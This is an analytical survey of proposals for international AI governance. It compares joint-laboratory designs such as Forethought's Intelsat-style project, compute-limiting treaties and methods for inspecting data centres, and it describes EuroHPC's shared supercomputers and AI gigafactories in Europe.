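*A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025), a paper for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, starts from security risks rather than competitiveness. It examines the design choices for a laboratory shared by countries that have already decided on ambitious cooperation, and compares the laboratory with an "AGI Manhattan Project", in which one country would build artificial general intelligence alone. It also discusses how to prevent leaks and how the laboratory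 should identify and respond to a global security threat from advanced AI.

The proposals model their operating rules on Biosafety Level 4 laboratories, which handle the most dangerous viruses. This precedent puts the focus on what may enter and leave the building rather than on who owns it. Applied to AI, it would suggest that scientists need approval before starting an experiment, that only cleared staff may work with the model, and that findings may leave the site but model weights may not. A state could host or own such a laboratory and still be bound by common containment rules.

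The comparison with a virus laboratory is limited because partners in an AI laboratory may be paying largely to use the model, while nobody who pays for a virus laboratory wants the virus released. The partners would press for exceptions to containment as soon as the model became valuable, so the rules would need to settle in advance who can authorise its release.

A CIGI discussion paper, listed on the Australian research library APO's page *Centre for International Governance Innovation*, had already proposed a framework convention on global AI challenges with specific supporting protocols. A joint laboratory could have its own protocol, so that a country could accept the general principles without paying for the site. Wasil and colleagues cite earlier work by Cass-Beggs and others for the idea that only certain kinds of advanced AI development would take place in a joint project.

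### An "Intelsat for AGI"

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) has the most exact voting rules of these proposals and includes a draft treaty in plain English. The philosopher William MacAskill, who also posted the proposal as *My favourite version of an international AGI project* (2026), describes it as work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong. Forethought prefers Intelsat to CERN or the Manhattan Project as a model because it expects AGI to have mainly commercial uses, as communications satellites did.

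Forethought proposes nine founding members. Five are the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), which already share intelligence. It includes the other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, because the semiconductor industry depends on them. Taiwan, the most obvious omission, could join later. Forethought leaves it out of the founding group to make it easier for China to become an ordinary member.

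The project would divide its equity as follows:

| Holder | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| All countries in good standing | 10% |
| Later buyers, including companies | 23% |

Companies could buy shares but would have no votes. The project would own its models and other intellectual property and hire one or more AI companies to do the development. Half of its computing capacity would be in the United States and half in other founding countries.

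Members would give up most frontier training of their own. Under the draft treaty, nobody in a member country may train a model with more than 10<sup>27</sup> floating-point operations (the basic steps of computer arithmetic) without the project's approval. The trainer would also have to accept oversight to show that the model could not meaningfully automate AI research. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each performing 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at full speed, would reach the limit in about 116 days. The project could change the limit as algorithms improved, without amending the treaty.

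Countries outside the project would be in good standing if they verifiably respected the same limit and did not attack members. Countries in good standing would receive a share of the profits, access to selected models through an interface, and a promise that the project would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Members would exclude countries that did not meet these conditions from all AI-related trade.

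Ordinary questions need a simple majority of votes, and major decisions need two-thirds. Major decisions include the choice of contractor, limits on the values developers give the model, deployment, the release of weights, enforcement, amendments to the treaty, and a responsible scaling policy, which sets safety conditions for more capable models. Individual training runs, whether inside or outside the project, are not listed as major decisions, so a simple majority could approve them. The United States has a majority by itself. As the draft is worded, it could license an American company to exceed the limit and refuse the same permission to a Japanese one.

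The treaty would be provisional, with definitive arrangements to follow within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came sooner. As with Intelsat, the less powerful partners would have to wait for better terms, possibly until after AGI existed.

### Who decides in the two fullest designs

| | European joint undertaking | Intelsat for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the site | A public EU body, though host countries may finance their own computing hubs | The project controls the computing capacity; the draft does not settle who owns the buildings |
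| Who sets specifications | The leadership and expert boards, with member states approving the security framework | Two-thirds of votes for the model's values and the scaling policy; contractors do the technical work |
| Who approves training | The leadership, or the member states' board for significant increases in scale | A simple majority, within the scaling policy |
| Who may use the model | The public at first, then licensed firms, then customers of the institution's own service | Whoever a two-thirds majority allows |
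| Which layer decides | EU treaty and legislation, then board documents | Almost everything in one treaty, then votes |
| How a member leaves or is removed | Suspension and expulsion for serious breaches | No clause on withdrawal or expulsion |

Forethought's draft also has no clauses on liability, disputes between members or export controls, all of which the station treaty covers in long articles. The omission matters most for technical data, because half the chips would be on American soil and US export law could still restrict what foreign partners learned there. Although the draft has no exception like Article 19 of the station treaty, it gives partners no explicit right to the data and no procedure for cases where a host's law forbids a transfer.

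### More members, more leaks

Every new partner adds people who could copy the model weights or pass on a training method. Urenco had only three governments to coordinate, yet it lost its centrifuge secrets through a subcontractor's employee. Forethought accepts that a joint project would be harder to secure than one run by the US government alone, but thinks government involvement could make it more secure than one run by a private company.

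Petropoulos and colleagues would divide the work so that a university in a partial member state could study open questions without entering the secure site. This would limit the damage from any one leak, but some members would be paying for an institution whose most important work they could not see. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an allied partnership with all its clusters in the United States under American guard, and predicts that applying strict security to everyone would hurt recruitment and slow research.

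Forethought's main proposal relies partly on encryption, which it includes only "if technically feasible". Each founder would hold one part of the encrypted weights, and nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. The scheme would protect a stored copy well, but it is much less clear that it would protect a working model, because chips need usable weights to train a model or answer a query. The host could try to copy the weights at that point unless the hardware blocked its access.

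### What 52% of the equity buys

A partner with most of the shares can win every ordinary vote. Forethought defends this as necessary to secure American participation, since the likely alternative is an AI industry that the United States dominates without partners. The two-thirds rule is supposed to protect the other partners, but its effect depends on how the project counts votes.

If the rule means two-thirds of all equity, a major decision needs at least 66.7%. The United States and the other eight founders together hold 67%, so until other countries buy voting shares, virtually all the founders would have to agree to pass a major decision, and even a small founder could block it.

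The result reverses if the rule counts only shares that carry votes. Companies have no votes, and neither, it seems, do non-members, because the draft lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership. Before anyone bought any of the remaining 23%, the founders would be the only voters:

US share of votes = 52 ÷ (52 + 15) ≈ 77.6%

The United States could then make every major decision alone, including changes to the treaty. Later sales to other countries would reduce its share of the votes, but sales to companies would not. If companies bought at least 12 of the 23 percentage points, the United States would keep two-thirds of the votes even if other countries bought the rest. The main proposal gives it "52% of votes", which suggests the first way of counting, but the treaty text allows either.

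Forethought's main proposal has three further checks on American power. Major decisions also need the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so the United States would have to persuade five others. The leaders of all the founding countries have access to kill switches in the data centres, and the founders share control of the encrypted weights. None of these checks appears in the draft treaty, so a government that signed it as written would not get the protections that make the proposal attractive to smaller partners.

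The proposal leaves open whether one government could use the kill switches alone or whether several would have to act together. If one could, each founder would have a veto over every training run, even if it was acting out of resentment or under foreign pressure. If several were needed, the switches might be too slow to stop a host that was seizing its own data centres.

Smaller countries would have some leverage outside the voting rules. Forethought recommends that they form a coalition before they approach Washington, and lists threats they could make, such as withholding the lithography machines that chipmakers need or building an "Airbus for AGI". Public AI (2025) presents a policy brief by Joshua Tan and three others that supports a similar idea in its own right, an "Airbus for AI" that would be an international laboratory with public and private funding. But the smaller countries'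 leverage is greatest before the treaty exists, and they lose much of it once they have supplied the machines and the chips are running in America.

The European design excludes any superpower that would dominate the laboratory. Its largest investors could still gain influence through weighted votes, so the blueprint suggests that strategic decisions might need a supermajority among the founders as well as among all full members. It leaves the exact threshold to negotiation.

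### Why a company would join

The leading developers already have models, customers and staff. Joining a joint laboratory would mean sharing valuable secrets and accepting political control. Ho and colleagues saw this as an obstacle even for a project limited to safety research, since giving it access to their models could harm the developers' business.

Petropoulos and colleagues propose offering companies partial rights to inventions from programmes they help fund, licences for the institution's models, and capacity on secure computers. These terms might suit a drug company or a chipmaker but are less likely to attract a frontier developer, which would have only an advisory role in governance. The institution could not make up for this with money, because its three-year budget is less than half of the $80 billion that Microsoft planned to spend on infrastructure in 2025.

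Forethought's project would offer companies more. It would pay for training runs three to ten times larger than they could otherwise afford, and governments could help with power plants, planning permission and large advance orders for chips. The company that won the contract would benefit. Its competitors could buy shares, but they would need the project's permission to continue their own work above the training limit. Their main reason to cooperate would be that the law required it. Members could promise such laws in the treaty, but each member's parliament would still have to pass them and impose them on some of its most powerful companies.

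### Slowing the race or joining it

A joint laboratory would be one more competitor if everyone else carried on as before, although supporters often present it as an alternative to competition between companies and states. This objection applies directly to projects by countries that are behind. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) argues that countries other than the United States and China could pool enough computing capacity to produce frontier models within a few years. It also notes that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in those countries. But it forecasts that they would need much more investment to keep up as the frontier moves, so they would still be in a race.

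A strong project in neutral hands could make the race less dangerous. Ho and colleagues suggest that it would make falling behind less strategically damaging for any one country. Petropoulos and colleagues hope that the safety rules of their proposed institution would set an example for the industry. Both effects are possible, but neither requires a rival to slow down. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) propose that the two main rivals, the United States and China, jointly back the world's best AI laboratory. This could ease the race between them, but only if neither ran a competing project at home.

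Forethought instead wants a monopoly, at least for a time. When its models became dangerous, a project far ahead of everyone else could pause for some months without being overtaken. To get that lead, it would fund much larger training runs, which would bring AGI closer. MacAskill accepts an earlier arrival in exchange for more control over the final stages. This looks like a bad choice if the lead turns out to be small, because the project would then have sped up the technology without gaining the time to be careful. Forethought also concedes that a coalition of democracies is less likely than a UN-led project to include China, and that leaving China out could lead to racing or conflict.

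These proposals therefore depend on limiting training outside the joint laboratory. MAGIC would do this through a moratorium, and the Future of Life Institute would let countries accumulate large amounts of compute only if they made a verifiable commitment to safe practices. All these plans require checks on data centres that the joint laboratory does not own, including those of states that refused to join. Joint ownership of one site gives the partners no right to enter the others, so even the most centralised proposals need a system of inspection.

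## Proposals to inspect AI data centres that stay in national hands, 2023 to 2026

Under an inspection scheme, owners keep their data centres and outsiders check that the owners respect agreed limits. Even rivals could in principle accept this arrangement. But owners may want to deceive the inspectors, so the scheme depends on methods of checking that produce reliable evidence.

The proposals from 2023 to 2026 differ on whether companies should be able to train ever larger models under supervision or have to stop at a fixed size, and on whether China should be a member.

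### Access to chips in exchange for inspection

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, dated September 2024, Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge combines four institutions:

- national regulation of training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP)
- an International AI Agency, which would set common standards, monitor compliance and spread the benefits of AI
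- a Secure Chips Agreement, whose members would sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to states that the agency found compliant
- a partnership of the United States, its allies and leading companies to train frontier models

A company would notify its national regulator before any training run above a set FLOP threshold. As the rules tightened, it might also have to submit a risk assessment, and eventually get permission to start. During the run, auditors would receive anonymised reports on how the data centre was using its chips. Afterwards, the regulator could delay the model's release until independent testers had examined it. The threshold would rise over time so that the rules covered only a few frontier systems.

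The international agency would monitor companies and their sites directly. It would begin with simple checks, such as whether a company had published the safety policy it promised, and then add remote monitoring. Last, it would visit data centres, but only the largest. Belfield expects the whole structure to take years or decades to build. Its basis in US regulation has already weakened, because in January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order that required companies to report large training runs.

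The chip agreement would put pressure on states to comply. It is modelled on a rule in the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) that restricts nuclear exports to states without safeguards. Advanced chips go out of date within a few years at most, so a state that lost access could not rely on a stockpile for long. The agreement would need few members, because the main producers are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

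China would probably stay outside the plan because of its rivalry with the United States, its objections to American export controls and the risk of espionage. This is the plan's biggest weakness, because members would have no right to inspect the rival whose training runs worried them most. Denying China chips has not left it far behind; *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) puts the American lead at about seven months.

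The allied partnership would move the plan towards joint ownership. Chip makers would sell their newest products to it first, and perhaps only to it, until most frontier training took place there. Allies would share the costs, but Belfield thinks the US government would probably consult them and make the decisions itself. The international agency could inspect the partnership's site and the firms that it licensed to hold its models.

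### The draft agreement of November 2025

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, offer a complete treaty text with commentary. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until they can develop it safely. They think this could take decades. The draft therefore limits training itself:

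| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | No report or approval |
| From 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Advance report, approval by inspectors on site, approved techniques only |
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Banned, apart from exceptions for uses such as medical technology |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | Banned |

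The ban's threshold is a hundredth of the one at which Belfield's scrutiny would begin. It is also below the 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, so companies could not repeat some of the training they have already done. Scher and colleagues set the threshold low because nobody knows at what size a model becomes dangerous, and because better methods get more out of the same computation.

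Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. This cutoff follows from the training limits. An undeclared cluster of 16 H100s, running at half its top speed in a low-precision format, would need about a week to reach the reporting threshold of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and two years to reach the ban at 10<sup>24</sup>. Members would have 120 days to find and register their clusters, and would update the register at least every 90 days. They would also give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips and wait for approval. Large data centres could stay where they are, in private hands.

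Two bodies would run the agreement. The Executive Council would at first consist of the United States and China, which would have to agree on every decision. A Technical Body under a director-general would keep the registers, coordinate inspections and propose changes to the technical rules, though either council member could veto those changes. The director-general could immediately change the training limits, the size of cluster that must be declared or the list of restricted research if delay would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. The council alone could also amend the main text, although other members would receive an explanation and could make suggestions.

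These terms are hard on countries other than the United States and China. A Japanese company that wanted to train a medium-sized model, for example, would have to show the Technical Body all its code and data and get written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector. Japan would have no inspector at a similar run in the United States or China. The Technical Body would also pass everything it learned, unfiltered, to the American and Chinese governments. Scher and colleagues defend the arrangement as a reflection of power, since no agreement would work without both countries, and they leave room for a larger council.

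A member that suspects a hidden site can request a challenge inspection, the draft's strongest inspection right, which requires the host to open the site within 24 hours. But the council has to approve the inspection by consensus, and the draft does not exclude a council member from voting on its own case, so the United States and China could each block an inspection at home. If one did, the other would have to rely on satellites, intelligence and informants, which the draft encourages both to use.

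Unlike the space station treaty, the draft has no general exception for national law. It covers military and intelligence sites, but allows more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors there. Members may not prosecute an official who reveals a secret cluster to the Technical Body, and they must offer asylum to informants from other countries. A state whose secrecy laws punish such disclosures would have to change those laws to comply.

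Violations could lead to sanctions and, as a last resort, to cyberattacks or military strikes on data centres, including those of states that never joined. A state could decide on its own to strike, and the council would review the action. Many governments might find this harder to accept than the inspections.

### A treaty that makes training conditional on audits

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose that companies be allowed to continue developing AI above a compute threshold only under strict oversight. Auditors would examine the model and how the company protects its weights and manages risk. An international network of national testing institutes would supervise the audits and could pause development if it judged the risk unacceptable.

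There is little agreement on where to set such a threshold. The treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review would start regulation anywhere from 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, a ten-thousand-fold range. Some add a higher threshold, above which only a joint international laboratory could train models, and a few add another for a ban. One draft treaty would have its members review the number at least once a year, while other researchers want a review every couple of months.

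A conditional treaty also depends on what audits can prove. Britain's AI Security Institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. The researcher Luca Righetti points out that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous, since it may answer questions about biology without being able to help a novice make a weapon. Many results will therefore be inconclusive, and the outcome will depend on who has the burden of proof. Most projects will continue if the institutes must show danger before they can pause one. Few companies could convincingly show safety with present methods if that were required instead.

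The treaty would also rely on the access each institute has in its own country. The most thorough tests require security clearance, so an institute may be able to run them only on domestic models. The other members would then have to accept its results. IAEA inspectors, by contrast, come from outside the state they inspect.

### What inspectors could measure

Past agreements suggest that promises without inspection are weak. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and Russia's president Boris Yeltsin later admitted that his country had broken it. In the 1990s American drug companies lobbied against adding inspections because they feared for their trade secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention does have inspectors, and its members have declared 97 production facilities and verifiably destroyed most of them. Wasil and colleagues compared nuclear, chemical, biological and export-control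 agreements and likewise stressed robust verification, along with incentives to join and ways to adapt as technology changes.

Researchers have proposed four main methods for inspecting AI data centres. No inspectorate has yet tested them under any of the proposed treaties, because none is in force.

To set up a chip register, the maker gives each chip a unique number at the factory, and every later holder reports when it sells or moves the chip. Auditors visit a random sample of sites and compare the chips there with the register. If one is missing, the last recorded holder is responsible. Belfield thinks reports from six companies, including Nvidia, its manufacturer TSMC and the largest cloud providers, would be enough to start the register.

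Auditors could also check a chip's location remotely. They send the chip a coded challenge that only it can answer and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from a chip no more than 1,000 kilometres away. The owner can delay the reply but cannot make it travel faster. The method fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key and uses it elsewhere.

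A register shows how much computing power a company or army has and where it is, but not what the chips are doing. Registering new chips is mainly record-keeping and needs only fairly simple technology. Chips already sold are harder to trace. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find sites with 10,000 H100s or the equivalent, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect serious difficulty below 100. Their own limit is far lower, at 16.

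Site inspection is the most familiar method. The owner declares the building and its equipment. Inspectors then count the chips, check serial numbers and cables, look for tampering, and install seals and cameras. They may later return at short notice. The IAEA already operates more than 1,400 cameras and has over 23,000 seals in place, so the procedures are mature, although their use on AI chips is not. Inspectors may learn how a company arranges its hardware, which competitors would like to know, and at a military site they may learn much more. Belfield proposes reducing this exposure by letting inspectors open only randomly chosen racks. An inspection can confirm that the chips are present, but a rack training a banned model looks much like one answering customers' questions.

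Measurements of power, heat and network traffic can help to distinguish training a model from running a finished one. Inspectors place meters outside the computers and compare the readings with the work the owner has declared. The meters show when and how heavily a site is being used, but little about what it is computing. Chips that train a model together must exchange far more data than chips that run a finished one. Inspectors could therefore also require slow cables between groups of chips, which would leave the chips useful for answering queries but poor for training. The instruments are ordinary, but how to interpret the readings is less settled, because the difference in network traffic depends on the training methods of 2025. The draft agreement would restrict research on training across scattered sites partly for this reason.

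Checks of training records look at the computation itself. The owner logs the code, the data and saved versions of the model at intervals. An inspector picks a stretch between two saved versions, reruns it on trusted chips and compares the result with the later version. A large mismatch suggests a false log. The inspector then has to ask whether the declared jobs account for everything the chips could have done, which resembles the bookkeeping in a nuclear plant:

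unexplained computation = number of chips × speed × time − declared computation

A site with 10,000 H100s running for 30 days at half their rated speed of 9.9 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second would perform about 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. An 8% error in counting these operations would be enough to hide a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the size at which the draft's ban begins. At a site with 100,000 chips, a 0.8% error would be enough. Accounts this precise would be difficult to keep, so inspectors would probably need several methods at once.

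This method also exposes the code, the data and the weights, which are the most valuable secrets. The draft would give the Technical Body's staff only supervised and logged access to the data, and forbid inspectors to take storage devices or data off the site. The weights would have less protection, because the owner would have to hand over saved versions of the model to the Technical Body on request, including the finished one. The method is the least mature of the four for use between rivals. Scher and colleagues call research on AI verification "nascent".

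Security features built into the chips could eventually replace much of the physical access. They could report what kind of work a chip was doing, or stop the chip unless several governments renewed its permission. A 2024 study that Scher and colleagues cite estimated that features able to resist a capable state would take two to five years to develop. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress and thought the estimate still applied, so the features would be ready in 2027 at the earliest. Until then, their draft would require inspectors to stay on site or the chips to stay switched off.

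All four methods are better at detecting the training of a new model than the misuse of an existing one. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it was not obvious that existing models could do research well enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. Since then, AI has come to do a growing share of the leading developers' research. Inspectors may now need to know what a finished model is working on, which requires much more intrusive monitoring.

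### How the terms for leaving affect the decision to join

A government deciding whether to join will also want to know how it can leave. In a paper for a July 2026 workshop, Finke argues that being able to leave matters especially for AI because views of its risks and benefits probably change faster than in other fields. A state that sees no acceptable way to leave may refuse to sign, or sign and later cheat. The paper assumes an agreement between China and the NATO countries that limits training compute, in which no member can switch off another's chips. The main consequence for a state that cheated would then be damage to its reputation.

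Finke recommends an initial term of five years. During that time a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits, covering uncontrolled AI, catastrophic misuse and social disruption. If the members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. None of the earlier treaties the paper surveys specifies the conditions under which its restrictions would become unnecessary. However, if companies expect the limits to lapse on a fixed date, they can spend the last years preparing for a rapid expansion.

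A member could also withdraw on four months' notice after "extraordinary events", a phrase found in several arms control treaties. Finke derives the period from a scenario in which an outsider obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest such project so far took about four months, so members could withdraw in time to stay ahead of the outsider. In a study of 86 international agreements, 28% had notice periods of roughly four months or less.

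The draft agreement of 2025 makes leaving much harder. It requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must surrender its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them unusable. That would protect the remaining members, but a government would have to accept when it joined that it would lose an industry if it left. A four-month notice period is easier to accept but less safe, because a member that already had large data centres could start a prohibited run the day its notice expired.

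History gives some support to both sides. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 by the agreed procedure. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003, which many other members refused to recognise, and went on to test nuclear weapons despite sanctions. An exit clause could not have prevented those tests, but a duty to give up equipment before leaving might have exposed the violation earlier. Finke would omit the right to withdraw if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI, so the case for an easy exit depends on how many capable states stay outside the agreement.

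### Chips, uranium and copies

Most of these designs borrow from nuclear inspection. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviews 43 works that compare AI to nuclear technology. She finds that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, for instance as a warning about what failed in nuclear governance.

The nuclear comparison works best for hardware. Like enriched uranium, advanced chips are expensive, countable and hard to make, and their supply is even more concentrated. Belfield notes that between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide make each of the sensitive goods on the main nuclear export list, whereas many steps in chip production have only one to three companies. Only one firm, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the most advanced lithography machines. Taiwan produces most AI chips but could not easily join a treaty as a state. Nuclear inspection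 faces the same problem, so the IAEA inspects Taiwan's plants under a three-way agreement with the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest copying that agreement for AI.

Chips are harder to detect than uranium because they give off no radiation. The larger difference is that anyone who holds a model's weights can copy them at almost no cost, whereas a country that wants more enriched uranium has to enrich it. In mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models already exceeded the draft's training limit, and developers had published the weights of many of them. No inspector could recover all the copies. The draft sets a lower limit for further training, which is meant only to prevent large improvements to these models.

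Training also becomes more efficient, while the amount of uranium in a bomb changes little. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. If that continued, a model that takes 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP today would take 10<sup>22</sup> in a little over four years:

10<sup>24</sup> ÷ 3<sup>4.2</sup> ≈ 10<sup>22</sup>

Someone could then train it on sixteen H100s in a week without reporting it to anyone. The limits would have to keep falling, and eventually inspectors would be looking for ordinary computers. Belfield concedes that the case for all four institutions would be much weaker if progress no longer depended on huge data centres.

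The draft would therefore also ban or monitor research that makes general-purpose training more efficient. Counting chips cannot enforce such a ban, because a few people with common hardware can develop a new method. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they work and be stationed in some organisations. This would intrude on far more people than nuclear safeguards do, and it might still miss a small group.

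In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy under the Baruch Plan. According to one study in Hatz's review, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and the NPT became possible only when both powers were vulnerable and wanted to stop others from getting the bomb. China would have the same objection to Belfield's chip agreement, which would formalise an American-led monopoly. The 2025 draft avoids this by giving China a veto equal to that of the United States, but every other member would have less power than those two.

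## Shared computing sites in Europe and the Gulf, 2018 to 2026

Governments already share some AI computing sites, though without the training limits that the inspection proposals would impose. In Europe, a public body founded in 2018 buys supercomputers, and its members divide the computing time. In the Gulf, the United States has allowed advanced chips into Abu Dhabi on conditions it largely sets.

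### From the EU regulation to a single machine

The European body, EuroHPC, is a joint undertaking of the kind Petropoulos and colleagues proposed for their laboratory. According to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), it has deployed 12 supercomputers and oversees 19 "AI factories", which combine computers suited to AI with technical help for users.

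EuroHPC's rules have four layers. The top layer is a regulation that national ministers adopted in the Council of the European Union in 2021, under the EU's existing treaty. The layers below it are the decisions of a governing board, a hosting agreement for each machine, and access rules for users. The regulation, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, keeps EuroHPC in existence until the end of 2033. The Council has amended the regulation for AI without renegotiating the EU treaty.

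The governing board represents the EU and the participating states, and its voting rules depend on the subject. States have equal votes on general administration. Choosing a host requires a qualified majority, which takes account of population. Only the EU and the states that contribute to a machine may vote on buying and running it.

A hosting entity, often a national computing centre, applies to EuroHPC to run a supercomputer and proposes its general specifications. Independent experts evaluate the application, and EuroHPC's board selects the host. EuroHPC signs the hosting agreement before it starts to buy the machine, so the parties settle liability, security, acceptance tests and quality of service at the design stage. EuroHPC buys and owns the machine, and the host operates it. After at least five years, EuroHPC may transfer the machine to the host for its remaining value.

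EU law governs the hosting agreement, and the host country's law fills any gaps. The Court of Justice of the European Union has jurisdiction over disputes. A partner cannot block a case merely by withholding consent, whereas a space station partner can block arbitration that way.

### How members divide the time

The EU pays up to half of the purchase price and half of the running costs of its largest machines. The host state or a group of states pays most or all of the rest. The EU's share of computing time equals its share of the total cost. If it paid €200 million towards a machine that cost €500 million to buy and run, it would receive 40% of the time, and the states would divide the other 60% among themselves. This rule leaves much less to negotiate than the station partners had when they bargained over their usage shares. It also gives states with little money little computing time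 of their own.

The EU's portion is open to users from any member state and from non-EU countries associated with the relevant EU programmes. Public researchers can use it for free, as can small companies for their own innovation projects. Most users apply through open calls, and independent experts judge the applications. The board can also give computing time directly to strategic projects, and the EU can request time for emergencies or for needs it considers essential to its security and defence.

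Countries outside the EU can join EuroHPC if they are associated with the EU's research or digital programmes. Norway, for example, can help pay for a machine, receive a share of its computing time and vote on how the partners operate it. Norway cannot host one, because every EuroHPC supercomputer must be in an EU member state. Like the non-EU members of the proposed laboratory, it has no vote on the EuroHPC legislation.

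### AI factories and gigafactories

The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2024) added AI factories to EuroHPC's work. It allowed EuroHPC to buy supercomputers designed mainly for training large AI models, and it let existing hosts apply to become AI factories. Payment and ownership arrangements stayed much the same.

In January 2026, the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) introduced gigafactories, which must have at least three to four times as many advanced AI processors as the most powerful AI factories. Private consortia will build and run the gigafactories.

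| | AI supercomputers under the 2024 rules | Gigafactories under the 2026 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The EU pays up to half of purchase and running costs, and participating states pay most or all of the rest | The EU pays up to 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, states at least match it, and the consortium pays the rest and the running costs |
| Who owns the machine | EuroHPC | The consortium, under the current call for bids |
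| Who selects the site | The governing board | The governing board |
| Who operates it | A host representing one or more states | A host chosen by the consortium |
| How much time the EU receives | The same share as it pays, up to 50% | An amount proportional to its payment |

The 2026 regulation would also have let EuroHPC own part of each gigafactory, but in the current call EuroHPC chose to buy computing time instead. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) describes the public role as that of an "anchor customer", whose advance orders make the project less risky for investors. A six-and-a-half-year framework contract sets the general terms, and the computing time is ordered through specific contracts under it.

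The call is for four medium-sized sites and three large ones. A large site must start with the equivalent of at least 40,000 Nvidia H100 chips and expand to 100,000. JUPITER in Germany, the most powerful existing AI factory, has about 24,000. At full size, a large site could reach the training limit in Forethought's draft treaty within months.

The EU has firmly committed €200 million to each large site and €100 million to each medium one, or €1 billion in total. The 17% cap still applies, so a large site would have to spend at least €1.18 billion on computing equipment in the first phase to receive the full amount:

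€200 million ÷ 0.17 ≈ €1.18 billion

A further €4 billion for expansion depends on the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028. EuroHPC expects each gigafactory to cost at least €4–5 billion, so private investors have to provide most of the money. As a result, EuroHPC has less control over the sites that could train the largest models than over the smaller machines it owns.

### Who can block a decision

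The EU has half of the board's votes on the choice of gigafactories, and its member states have the other half. A decision needs the support of the EU and at least 55% of the participating member states, representing 65% of their combined population. Non-EU members have no vote on the choice.

Each selected site then has a public governance body, with representatives of the European Commission and of the states that fund the site. The consortium manages daily operations, but it needs this body's approval for three kinds of decision:

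- access agreements with foreign organisations that might raise security or strategic concerns
- major changes to the site's ownership or finances, including moving critical assets outside the EU
- a significant change in the site's strategic purpose

When the EuroHPC board makes decisions about a site's governance body, states vote in proportion to their contributions to that site, and a decision needs 75% of all votes. The tender rules give the example of two states that contribute €120 million and €80 million. If the EU holds half the votes here too, the first state has 30% and the second 20%. Of the two, only the first could block a decision alone. A non-EU state that helped to fund a gigafactory could have a seat on its governance body, even though it had no vote on the site's location.

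### Security conditions

For AI supercomputers, the board can, for security reasons, limit which suppliers take part. The gigafactory rules are more detailed and require each consortium to be led by a coordinator based in the EU and under European control. "Control" includes indirect influence, such as through special voting rights or financial links, so a European subsidiary of an American company would normally fail the test. Qualified staff of the coordinator or host must run critical services from within the EU, and the site's operating data must stay there. Bidders must also explain how they will protect the site from laws that foreign governments seek to apply beyond their own borders.

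The call has wider eligibility rules for consortium members other than the coordinator and the host. These members may come from countries associated with the EU's programmes, countries in the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), or states with certain technology partnerships with the EU.

The general rules on European control and data storage have a large exception for major customers. An American cloud company, for example, could rent part of a gigafactory and run its own services there without being subject to those rules. The site must still screen the final users of all its computing capacity, including any that the company resells. If the company offered computing time to a foreign laboratory that worried the EU, the governance body would have to approve the arrangement first.

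Screening can establish who is using the chips, but it is less likely to reveal what a trusted customer is training, especially if that customer controls the software and data in its part of the site. The call covers sensitive work that could have military uses, with added protection, but does not require sites to handle classified information. This avoids some of the clearance problems of a joint defence project but also excludes the most secret safety tests.

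### What the European rules say about model safety

The 2024 amendment limits access to projects that develop "trustworthy and ethical" AI in line with EU values. This gives EuroHPC grounds to reject a proposal before training starts, but the amendment does not define those terms or set a test for dangerous capabilities. It also does not require a second check after training, when the model may be able to do things that nobody predicted in the application.

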